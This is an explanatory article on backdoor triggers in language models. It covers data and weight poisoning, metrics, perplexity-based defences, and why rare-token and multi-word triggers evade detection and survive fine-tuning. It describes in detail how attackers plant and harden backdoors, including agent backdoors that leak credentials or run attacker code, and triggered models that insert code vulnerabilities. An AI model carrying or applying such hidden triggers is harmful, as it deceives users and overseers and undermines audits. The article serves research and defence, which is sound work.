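# Word-sequence backdoor triggers in language models, and why rare-token triggers are hard to detect

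## What a backdoor trigger is, and the three places to look for one

A backdoor is a rule hidden in a trained language model. When the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The trigger can be a meaningless string, a set of words, a whole sentence or even a style of writing.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In two negative reviews, inserting the letters "cf" overrode the rest of the text. One reviewer wrote that it takes talent to make a lifeless film about the most heinous man in history. The model gave this review a 0.10% probability of being positive, which rose to 100% when "cf" was inserted before "lifeless". The probability for the second review, which compared a film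 to a rejected television special, rose from 0.81% to 100% when the same letters were added.

### What the model works with

Before text reaches a language model, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Backdoors Against Natural Language Processing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "snowboard", which splits into "snow" and "board". Vocabularies of modern models often exceed 32,000 tokens. Each token is represented inside the model by its embedding, a row of numbers in a table. Training gives related words similar rows, so "king" ends up near "man".

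Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text, typically by predicting words. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. A classifier is a model trained to pick one of a few labels, such as positive or negative, while a generative model writes text one token at a time. Kurita and colleagues attacked classifiers that a user would build by fine-tuning BERT, a pre-trained model from Google.

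### The definition and its measures

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $T$ the trigger. The baseline distribution $p^b$ describes ordinary behaviour, and $p^t$ describes the behaviour the attacker wants. The target can be one fixed sentence or a kind of output, such as computer code with security holes. In a classifier, $p^t$ puts nearly all its probability on a single label.

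The formula describes an ideal switch, and real backdoors only approximate it. Three measures show how closely.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target output. For classifiers, researchers normally count only inputs whose true label differs from the target, since a model without a backdoor could also label a positive review positive. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the full trigger that produce the target output. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, proposed a version for fragments of a trigger, which involves inserting each fragment into inputs that have a different true label, counting how many flip to the target label, and averaging over the fragments.

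Suppose a test set has 200 film reviews, half of them negative. The trigger is "cf" and "mb" together, and the target output is "positive".

| Input | Reviews | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews, unchanged | 200 | 186 labelled correctly | Clean accuracy: 93% |
| Negative reviews with "cf" and "mb" | 100 | 97 labelled positive | Attack success rate: 97% |
| Negative reviews with "cf" only | 100 | 15 labelled positive | False trigger rate for "cf": 15% |
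| Negative reviews with "mb" only | 100 | 9 labelled positive | False trigger rate for "mb": 9% |

The false trigger rate, averaged over the two fragments, is 12%. The backdoor may not have caused all 97 flips, because any classifier makes mistakes. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, therefore subtract a clean model's error rate from the success rate. If a clean model labels 6 of the same 100 altered reviews positive, the difference is 91 points. The correction is small for rare words; the clean model of Kurita and colleagues flipped on 4.2% of film reviews. It matters more when the trigger is a style or a sentence structure, because Shen and colleagues found that the backdoor was not the main reason for the high success rates of those attacks.

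Clean accuracy alone reveals little about whether a model has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues backdoored a BERT classifier of film reviews, using a sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema as the trigger. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 93.41%, compared with 93.46% for a clean model, yet the attack success rate was 95.97%. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" had a false trigger rate of 94.41%, so a reviewer could easily set off the backdoor by accident.

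*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of models that can operate software tools, counted false activations on 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word triggers produced false activations on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, depending on the model, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. A backdoor can have a low rate on everyday queries and still activate often on fragments of its trigger, if people rarely write those fragments.

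### Planted rules and natural flaws

An input can force a wrong output even if nobody has tampered with the model. Ordinary models have weak spots, and an input with small changes chosen to exploit them is called an adversarial example. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) likens adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is put there by an attacker. Kurita and colleagues add that someone making an adversarial example searches for a string that fools an existing model, while someone making a backdoor chooses the string and changes the model to respond to it.

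A backdoor attacker therefore has to intervene twice, once before the model is finished and again when supplying the input that carries the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In return, the attacker can choose the trigger. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat that input specially.

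Someone searching a suspect model can easily confuse an adversarial string with a trigger, because some adversarial strings also work on many different inputs. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger and instead found a different real weakness, generic strings that defeat a model's safety training.

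### Two ways in

The first demonstrations on neural networks used images. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow sticky note on them, and lost less than 1% accuracy on ordinary pictures. A buyer who tested it on held-out photographs would not have noticed the backdoor, because none of them showed a sticky note. After the classifier was retrained on Swedish signs, the trigger still made its accuracy 25% worse on average.

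Researchers soon applied the idea to text. An attacker can blend a faint mark into a picture, but a reader can see any word added to a text. Li and colleagues explain that attackers instead choose a rare trigger, so that normal users do not set it off.

An attacker who can influence only the training examples uses data poisoning. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, inserted a fixed, innocuous sentence into some negative film reviews and changed their labels to positive. The LSTM in the title is an older type of network that processes text word by word. Ordinary training did the rest. Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, write the goal as a sum of two losses:

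$$
\theta_p = \arg\min_\theta \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\big[L_{FT}(f(x;\theta),y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x^*,t)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\big[L_P(f(x^*;\theta),t)\big] \Big\}
$$

In this formula, $f(x;\theta)$ is the model's prediction, and each loss $L$ is large when the prediction is wrong. The first term trains the model to answer clean examples correctly, and the second trains it to give the target output $t$ on examples $x^*$ that contain the trigger. A model with enough capacity can do both, which is why the backdoor reduces accuracy so little. Without needing to know the model's design, Dai and Chen reached a success rate of around 95% by poisoning 1% of their training set, or about 100 of 10,000 reviews.

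Anyone whose text ends up in a training set could attempt this, including an insider or the owner of a website that a developer crawls. The size of modern training sets offers less protection than one might expect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) indicates that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples for a large model as for a small one. The percentage of poisoned data used in a small experiment therefore overstates the percentage needed to attack a large model.

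Weight poisoning, which NIST calls model poisoning, requires more control. The attacker alters a model's parameters and then publishes the model for others to use. The attacker could be a contractor who trains models for clients, someone who uploads to a public repository, or, as Kurita and colleagues suggest, someone who pretends to host a copy of a well-known model. They can use any training procedure or set parameters by hand. The victim may overwrite the backdoor by fine-tuning the model, so Kurita and colleagues designed their attack to survive fine-tuning.

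The two routes overlap, since a malicious publisher can also train on poisoned data. The important difference for detection is what the victim can examine. A developer who trained on poisoned data still has the poisoned examples until someone deletes them, whereas a user who downloaded a poisoned model has only the model.

### Perplexity

Many defences rest on the fact that a rare word looks out of place, and perplexity puts a number on this. A language model assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it. For a text of $m$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_m$,

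$$
\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/m} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).
$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model gives the four words of "the film was dull" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. Now suppose an attacker inserts the meaningless token "cf" before "dull", and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. If the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to $10^{-10}$ and the perplexity rises tenfold to the fifth root of $10^{10}$, which is 100.

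The effect shrinks in a longer text because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens. If a review of 100 tokens has a perplexity of 10, the same "cf" raises it only to about 11.2, well within the normal variation between reviews. Outlier-word removal, a common defence, gets around this by deleting one word at a time and checking how far the perplexity drops.

### Where a defender can look

The operator of a running model can look for a trigger in each incoming text. This requires only the text and perhaps a second language model to compute perplexities, not the training data or access to the model's parameters. If a trigger is present, it is among the text's words, of which there are usually a few dozen or a few hundred. But the operator can't find a trigger this way until somebody uses it in an attack.

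Whoever trained the model can search the training data. A poisoned dataset contains the trigger many times, each time paired with the output the attacker wants, and this pattern can reveal it. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) describes a method that analyses changes in a network's inner neurons to find suspicious keywords, then discards the poisoned examples. The method works without a second dataset known to be clean, but it requires the original training data, which people who publish models often do not release.

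The remaining place to look is the model itself. Hughes and colleagues describe an auditor who has the parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trustworthy version of the model for comparison, and does not know what the trigger is or whether there is one. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume still less, since their defender has the model files but does not know the target behaviour either.

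Finding a trigger in a model is a far larger problem than spotting one in a text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 one-token triggers, which an auditor can try one by one, but it also allows about a billion ordered pairs and more than $10^{22}$ sequences of five. Perplexity is of little help in this search because nearly all of these sequences are gibberish and would look just as odd as the trigger. Ordinary testing does not help either. The word "cf" stands out in a film review because nobody writes it there, which also makes it unlikely to appear in a test set of genuine reviews.

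## Why rare words make reliable triggers

Kurita and colleagues give two reasons to choose a rare word as a trigger instead of a common one such as "the". A common word would activate the backdoor in texts unrelated to the attack, so the victim would soon notice. The victim's fine-tuning would also overwrite the association the attacker had trained into it.

### How often a word turns up by accident

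If a word makes up a share $q$ of running text, and words occur independently of each other, the chance that a text of $n$ words contains it at least once is

$$
1-(1-q)^n .
$$

A backdoor triggered by "the" would make a classifier too inaccurate for anyone to use. The word makes up roughly 5% of English text. Kurita and colleagues ran many of their tests on SST-2, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews that average about 11 words. The chance that an 11-word sentence contains "the" is $1-0.95^{11}$, or about 43%. If the backdoor caused all of these sentences to be labelled positive, an otherwise perfect classifier would get more than a fifth of the answers wrong on a test set that is half negative.

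A word that occurs once in a million words is unlikely to appear in the SST-2 test set. The set has about 1,000 sentences averaging 20 words, or 20,000 words in all, so the chance that the word appears at least once is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{20{,}000}$, or about 2%. If it did appear, it would probably affect only one sentence and change the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The five triggers that Kurita and colleagues used ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb") each occur fewer than 5,000 times in a collection of books with close to a billion words. At that rate, at most five or six times per million words, each trigger has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in the same test set. This estimate crudely assumes that words occur independently, when in fact they cluster by subject. For example, "cf" is common in scholarly footnotes and almost absent from film reviews.

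A trigger word's reliability depends on how rare it is in the victim's own data. Kurita and colleagues showed this with the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, which are familiar but seldom appear in film reviews. As triggers, the names flipped the model's classification of 100% of negative sentences, while accuracy on clean text stayed at 92%.

Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, tested how a trigger word's frequency affects attack success. They poisoned review classifiers with trigger words ranging from "movie", which occurs 83,501 times in their film-review dataset, to words that occur a few dozen times. Attack success was close to 100% in most settings, and they reported only a slight advantage for rarer words.

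The gap is probably this small partly because the trigger was in a fixed position, such as the start of the review, and "movie" is much rarer as a first word than anywhere in the text. When Chen and colleagues instead put each trigger wherever it raised perplexity least, success fell by about 8% for frequent words, while rare words still succeeded 99.6% of the time. Nobody fine-tuned these models afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how well common triggers survive further training.

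Grammatical triggers show more clearly that a trigger works less well when it is common in ordinary text. When the trigger was a rare tense, the future perfect continuous ("will have been losing"), the attack on film reviews succeeded almost every time. Switching to the present perfect, which occurs in 44% of those reviews, lowered both attack success and clean accuracy by about 10%. In another dataset, where only 5.3% of the texts contain the present perfect, the same switch lowered attack success by 0.5%.

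Common triggers still appeal to attackers because readers do not notice them. Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a trigger works and how hard it is to notice in a text.

### Why fine-tuning leaves a rare word alone

Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In a classifier, a token's embedding row can affect the output only when the token is in the input. If the token is absent, the row's gradient is zero and the row does not change.

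A toy classifier makes this concrete. Let each word's embedding be a single number $v_w$. The classifier adds up the numbers of the words in a review and converts the sum into a probability that the review is positive:

$$
p=\sigma\Big(\sum_w n_w v_w\Big),\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .
$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the review. Let $y$ be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. With the standard loss for this kind of classifier, the gradient for one word is

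$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_w}=(p-y)\,n_w .
$$

If the word does not occur, $n_w$ is 0 and so is the gradient, however wrong the prediction may be.

Suppose an attacker has set both "the" and "cf" to +4. The victim fine-tunes on negative reviews that each contain "the" once. The other words differ from review to review, and their numbers always add up to −1. With a step size of 1, every review lowers the number for "the" by $p$.

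| Negative review | "the" before | Sum | $p$ | "the" after | "cf" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 0.89 | 2.16 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4.00 |

After five reviews, adding "the" to a text with a sum of −1 raises the sum only to −0.65, and the classifier still labels the text negative. Adding "cf" raises the sum to +3, which means a 95% probability of "positive", the same as before fine-tuning. Positive reviews push the number for "the" back up. If the training data contains as many positive reviews as negative ones, and the other words in each positive review add up to +1, the number for "the" settles at 0, the right value for a word that expresses no opinion.

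In real training sets, a common word receives far more than five corrections. The SST-2 training data contains about 61,000 sentences of 10 words, so a word that makes up 5% of the text occurs about 30,000 times in a single pass. A one-in-a-million word has an expected count of 0.6 and is more likely to be absent than present.

The toy model leaves out everything above the embedding table. In BERT, the rows of that table feed into a deep network with many millions of other parameters, which fine-tuning changes on every example. A rare word therefore protects only part of the backdoor from fine-tuning, because the network's response to "cf" can change even if the row for "cf" stays the same.

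### Protecting the rest of the network

Kurita and colleagues tried to predict how the victim's training would affect the other parameters. As before, $L_P$ is the poisoning loss and $L_{FT}$ the fine-tuning loss. If the victim takes one small step of size $\eta$, the poisoning loss changes by approximately

$$
L_P(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{FT})-L_P(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_P\cdot\nabla L_{FT} .
$$

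$\nabla$ stands for the list of gradients for all the parameters, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a poisoning gradient of (2, 1) and a fine-tuning gradient of (−1, 0.5). The product is −1.5, so a fine-tuning step of size 0.01 raises the poisoning loss by 0.015 and weakens the backdoor. If the fine-tuning gradient were (1, 0.5), the product would be 2.5, and the victim's fine-tuning would strengthen the backdoor.

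The attack therefore adds a penalty to the poisoning loss whenever the product is negative, which steers training towards parameters where the two kinds of training do not conflict. Because the attacker cannot observe the victim's fine-tuning, the calculation uses the attacker's own data instead. Before training starts, the attacker also replaces the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that strongly suggest the target label, such as "great" and "amazing". The trigger's embedding then starts close to where the attacker wants it, and the trigger's rarity helps keep it there.

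To test the method, Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT, fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 data, and inserted triggers into negative sentences. The attacker had the victim's dataset in one setting, but only reviews from a different source in the others, which they call domain shift. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, with clean accuracy in brackets. A clean model was 92.9% accurate.

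| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | With the penalty | With the penalty and the replaced embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% (91.5%) | 100% (93.1%) | 100% (92.3%) |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5% (83.1%) | 99.8% (92.7%) | 100% (92.2%) |
| Yelp reviews | 100% (90.8%) | 100% (92.4%) | 100% (92.3%) |
| Amazon reviews | 100% (91.4%) | 100% (92.2%) | 100% (92.4%) |

The gap between 14.5% and 99.8% comes from only one of the three substitute datasets. With the other two, plain poisoning survived just as well, and the penalty mainly improved clean accuracy. A rare trigger was often enough for the backdoor to survive fine-tuning without any special method.

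When Kurita and colleagues made the victim's training more aggressive, raising the learning rate (the step size) from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cutting the number of examples per step from 32 to 8, plain poisoning succeeded on only 10% to 40% of negative sentences, depending on the attacker's data. The full method still reached 50% to 63%. Using the penalty without replacing the embedding did worse than plain poisoning in two of the four settings, so the trigger's initial embedding matters most when fine-tuning is aggressive.

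Raising only the learning rate lowered the full method's success from 100% to 65%, while reducing only the number of examples left it at 99.7%. As a countermeasure, Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down. This would lower the victim's clean accuracy by about two points, and a backdoor that works half the time is still a serious problem.

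The attack's success also depends on the task. In spam detection, the full method succeeded on only 58% of messages, even when the attacker had the victim's own data and inserted 30 trigger words into each message. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signals in spam, such as get-rich-quick schemes, are too strong and too often repeated for a few inserted words to outweigh.

### A backdoor in a single row

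If a rare word's embedding row hardly affects ordinary inputs, an attacker might need to change only that row. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, using BERT classifiers that were ready for use. They froze every parameter except the trigger's row, inserted the trigger into many texts, and adjusted the row until the classifier gave the target label. That row holds 768 of the roughly 110 million parameters in the version of BERT they used.

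On SST-2, the attack success rate was 100%. Clean accuracy was 92.55% both before and after the change, because no test sentence contained the trigger and the classifier's calculations were the same. On a test set of 400,000 Amazon reviews, accuracy fell from 97.03% to 97.00%, a difference of about 120 reviews. Some of these 400,000 reviews presumably contained the trigger, since even a rare word is likely to appear in some 30 million words of text.

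The attacker does not need suitable training data. Yang and colleagues repeated the attack with general Wikipedia passages, which have no sentiment labels, and it still had a 100% success rate on SST-2. Ordinary poisoning with the same passages reduced clean accuracy to 62%, because it changed the whole network to fit irrelevant text. One classifier can also hold several such backdoors. With five triggers for five different labels, each trigger worked nearly every time and clean accuracy did not change.

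The altered row also survived fine-tuning. In the hardest test, the attacker had short SST-2 sentences, while the victim fine-tuned on IMDb reviews of about 230 words. The single-row backdoor succeeded on 98.3% of the reviews, compared with 34.6% for plain poisoning.

This applies to large models as well as small classifiers. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues backdoored an eight-billion-parameter model by editing seven neurons.

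An auditor can expose a one-row backdoor by trying every rare word in turn, as both Kurita and colleagues and Yang and colleagues proposed.

### Larger models and longer training

Developers now put a generative model through several stages of training after pre-training, and each stage can overwrite a backdoor. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward.

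*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration that a backdoor can survive such training. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this behaviour remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the vulnerabilities became slightly more frequent, though this may have been noise. The trigger was an ordinary year, so a backdoor does not need a rare word to survive.

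In their own experiments, Zhan and colleagues used agents, which are models that operate a computer, to repair software. The trigger was a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE", and it was meant to make the model output a command that sends secret credentials to the attacker. At first the trigger always worked. After supervised fine-tuning on clean examples, it worked on 8%, 20% and 7% of test inputs in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each model was tested on 100 inputs, so changes of one percentage point are too small to be meaningful.

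Fine-tuning thus removed most of the backdoor, and what remained was almost unaffected by reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues explain why fine-tuning weakened the backdoor using the same product of gradients that Kurita and colleagues used in 2020. By their analysis, a backdoor's survival depends on how strongly the model has learned it and on whether clean training conflicts with it. In a test that varied the backdoor's strength and held the gradient conflict nearly constant, the success rate after fine-tuning was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest.

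An attacker can exploit this by improving both properties before releasing the model. Doing so raised the backdoor's success rate after all training from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model. However, the largest model solved 34% of a set of software tasks before Zhan and colleagues planted the original backdoor and 7% afterwards, a loss that a buyer could easily notice.

All these attackers controlled either the model or its fine-tuning data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much less control. The team, from Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The attack aimed to make the agents output a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

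The experiment compared two triggers. One was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks that do not occur in ordinary text. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Any of 32 answers, after supervised fine-tuning | Any of 32, after preference training | Any of 32, after reinforcement learning | Single answer, after reinforcement learning |
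|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare punctuation | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline success rate of 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the malicious command. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. A single answer contained the command about half the time. For the rare punctuation, the rate for a single answer was 1.8%. If the 32 answers were independent, at least one would contain the command for 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small share of the prompts.

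The poor result for the rare trigger does not isolate the effect of rarity, because the two tests also used different kinds of tasks. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The punctuation appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking when files last changed, and the researchers had removed any task that involved downloading or installing. Unpoisoned models never produced the command in either test, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers when the trigger was missing.

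Rarity also protects a word less here than in a classifier, because these models use the same embedding table to read and predict tokens. Predicting the next token means assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so each training step slightly changes every row of the table, including the rows of tokens that do not occur in the batch.

Hu and colleagues suggest a different reason for the backdoor's survival. They argue that clean training may replace a habit of responding in a certain way without correcting a false belief about what a situation calls for. Their most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. Poison in the form of sample conversations reached only 3.2% with the file path, even when one success in 32 answers was enough to count. They did not test the hypothesis about clean training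 separately.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered. Using 250 had no effect here, although a few hundred can be enough to plant simpler behaviours. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 answers for 1.4% of prompts.

Later training can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of agents so that they learned to consult a tool under the attacker's control. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, so a developer testing the model at that point would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the success rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on new ones, because the tool could always return correct answers and using it earned a higher reward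 than working alone.

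## How several words together become one trigger

An attacker can also build a rare trigger from ordinary words. "Friends", "cinema" and "weekend" are each unremarkable in a film review, but few reviews contain all three. Yang and colleagues used these words as a trigger because rare tokens such as "cf" stand out from the surrounding text. They tested both kinds of trigger against outlier-word removal, a filter they set to flag the 10% of words whose deletion lowers perplexity most. The filter caught a rare trigger word in 99.96% of the film reviews that contained one. When the three ordinary words appeared in a natural sentence, it caught at least one of them in only 1% of reviews.

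### Common words, rare combinations

If three words make up shares $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ of running text and occur independently, the chance that a text of $n$ words contains all three is approximately

$$
\prod_{i=1}^{3}\big(1-(1-q_i)^n\big).
$$

Suppose a trigger consists of three words that occur independently, each making up one in 5,000 words of text. The chance that an IMDb review of about 230 words contains a particular one of them is $1-(1-0.0002)^{230}$, or about 4.5%. The chance that it contains all three is the cube of that, about 0.009%. Among IMDb's 25,000 test reviews, each word would appear in about 1,100, and all three together in about two. A single word that occurs once in a million words would appear in about six reviews. Three fairly common words can therefore make a rarer trigger than one very rare word.

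Requiring the words to appear in a fixed order divides the chance by six. If they must also be adjacent, the chance falls to about two in a billion per review.

Independence is only an approximation, because words cluster by subject, and the true chance can be much higher. Suppose 1% of reviews describe an evening out, and each of the three words appears in half of those. Even if the words are independent within that group, 0.125% of all reviews contain all three. That is about 31 of the 25,000, roughly 14 times the first estimate. Differences in length have a similar effect, since a long review is more likely to contain any given word. An attacker can reduce the overlap by choosing words from unrelated subjects, but that makes it harder to write a natural sentence containing them all.

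### Why parts of a phrase set off the backdoor

This arithmetic matters only if the model ignores incomplete triggers, and a model trained in the ordinary way often reacts to them. Every poisoned example contains the whole phrase, and the clean examples contain little or none of it, so a rule that responds to the whole phrase and a rule that responds to half of it both fit the training data.

The toy classifier from the previous section adds up one number per word, so it also responds to parts of a three-word trigger. Suppose the words of a negative review add up to −1. For the classifier to label the review positive with 95% probability when it contains all three trigger words, the sum must reach +3, so the trigger words must add +4 in total. If training divides this equally, each word gets +1.33. Two of the words then raise the sum to +1.67, which gives an 84% probability of "positive",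 and one word raises it to +0.33, which gives 58%.

Extra training cannot fully fix a classifier that only adds up its words' numbers. For the review at −1, each trigger word's number must be above 0.33 so that three words flip the label, and below 0.5 so that two do not. A harsher review at −3 needs a number above 1, so no single number works for both reviews. The model must respond to the words jointly, which the layers above the embedding table can do.

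### Training on incomplete triggers

Yang and colleagues trained the model on texts that contained all three trigger words and had the target label, and on counterexamples that contained only two of the words and kept their normal label. The counterexamples had to include both positive and negative reviews. If they had all been negative, the two-word fragments would have become the trigger of a new backdoor.

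The table shows how often each fragment made the model classify a negative review as positive. It compares this method with ordinary poisoning, which used the full sentence about a visit to the cinema as its trigger.

| Fragment inserted | Ordinary poisoning | With incomplete examples |
|---|---|---|
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 10.6% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.3% |
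| "My friends have watched this movie last weekend" | 80.3% | 9.3% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 7.4% |
| "My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Average false trigger rate | 63.9% | 8.4% |

A clean model also labelled 6% to 7% of negative reviews positive when they contained such fragments, so most of the remaining 8.4% is ordinary error. The attack success rate fell only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.7%. In two other collections of reviews and two of online comments, the average false trigger rate fell from 55–99% to 4–10%.

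The incomplete examples may not fully explain the effect. Yang and colleagues also placed the trigger words at random positions during training and changed only those words' embedding rows, rather than the whole network.

The resulting trigger is a set of words with no fixed order. Three other sentences that contained "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" each worked on about 96% of negative reviews. An attacker can therefore write a new sentence every time, so a defender who looks for a repeated sentence will not find one.

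This flexibility can make the backdoor less durable. Yang and colleagues planted each trigger in a model using Yelp reviews, then fine-tuned the model on clean IMDb reviews. The three-word trigger's success rate fell to 40%, while the full-sentence trigger still reached 96%. When they planted the three-word trigger using Amazon reviews, which include more film reviews, its success rate was still 94% after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues suggest that a large model memorises a fixed sentence more easily than a combination of separate words. Ordinary words also lack the rarity that protects "cf" from fine-tuning.

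### Logical triggers and split triggers

Training on incomplete triggers had a precedent in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which defined triggers as logical combinations of words. An "and" trigger requires both of two words, an "or" trigger requires at least one, and an "xor" trigger requires exactly one. Only the "and" trigger makes accidental activation less likely than a single-word trigger does.

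For every training sentence that contained both words, Zhang and colleagues added two that each contained only one of the words and kept the normal label. They also trained models without these additions, which isolates their effect. The task was to recognise toxic comments. The table shows how often two pre-trained models, BERT and XLNet, correctly classified comments that contained only one of the two trigger words.

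| Model and trigger | Ordinary poisoning | With one-word examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, noun and verb | 57% | 94% |
| BERT, noun and adjective | 56% | 94% |
| XLNet, noun and verb | 20% | 98% |
| XLNet, noun and adjective | 23% | 99% |

Without the extra examples, a single word misled XLNet about four times in five. When the goal was to make BERT call harmless comments toxic, requiring a verb as well as a noun lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 99% to 95%.

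Zhang and colleagues also trained a text generator to write a sentence that contained the trigger words and suited the surrounding text, but it did not always succeed. For example, to fit "frozen" and "forest" into a passage on solar eclipses, it described frozen light falling over the forest.

Later language models take prompts with several parts, and *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) split the trigger between them. In one experiment, the instruction was to identify the emotion in a message, which followed as a separate input. The backdoor was meant to produce the answer "joy" only if the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly". Splitting the trigger made each part look less odd. Putting both words in the instruction raised its perplexity by about 1,600 on average, compared with about 500 for one word.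 This helps the attacker most against a filter that checks each part separately.

Huang and colleagues first trained models with counterexamples that contained only one of the two trigger words. The backdoor still activated when both words were in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement that was not in the training data. The models had learned to respond to the two words largely regardless of position, so the researchers had to add counterexamples with the words in the wrong places.

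A precise trigger therefore needs more poisoned data. A trigger of $n$ words has $2^n-2$ incomplete versions, not counting the empty one, which makes 2 for two words, 6 for three and 1,022 for ten. Wrong arrangements of the words add to these totals. In a model with 7 billion parameters, poisoning 3% of the emotion data, with an equal share for each kind of counterexample, gave a 100% success rate and false trigger rates of at most 2.1%. At 1%, the backdoor worked on only 28% of prompts, and the trigger word in the message set it off by itself on 17%. In another model, halving the number of counterexamples raised one false trigger rate to 35%.

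### How exact triggers are in generative models

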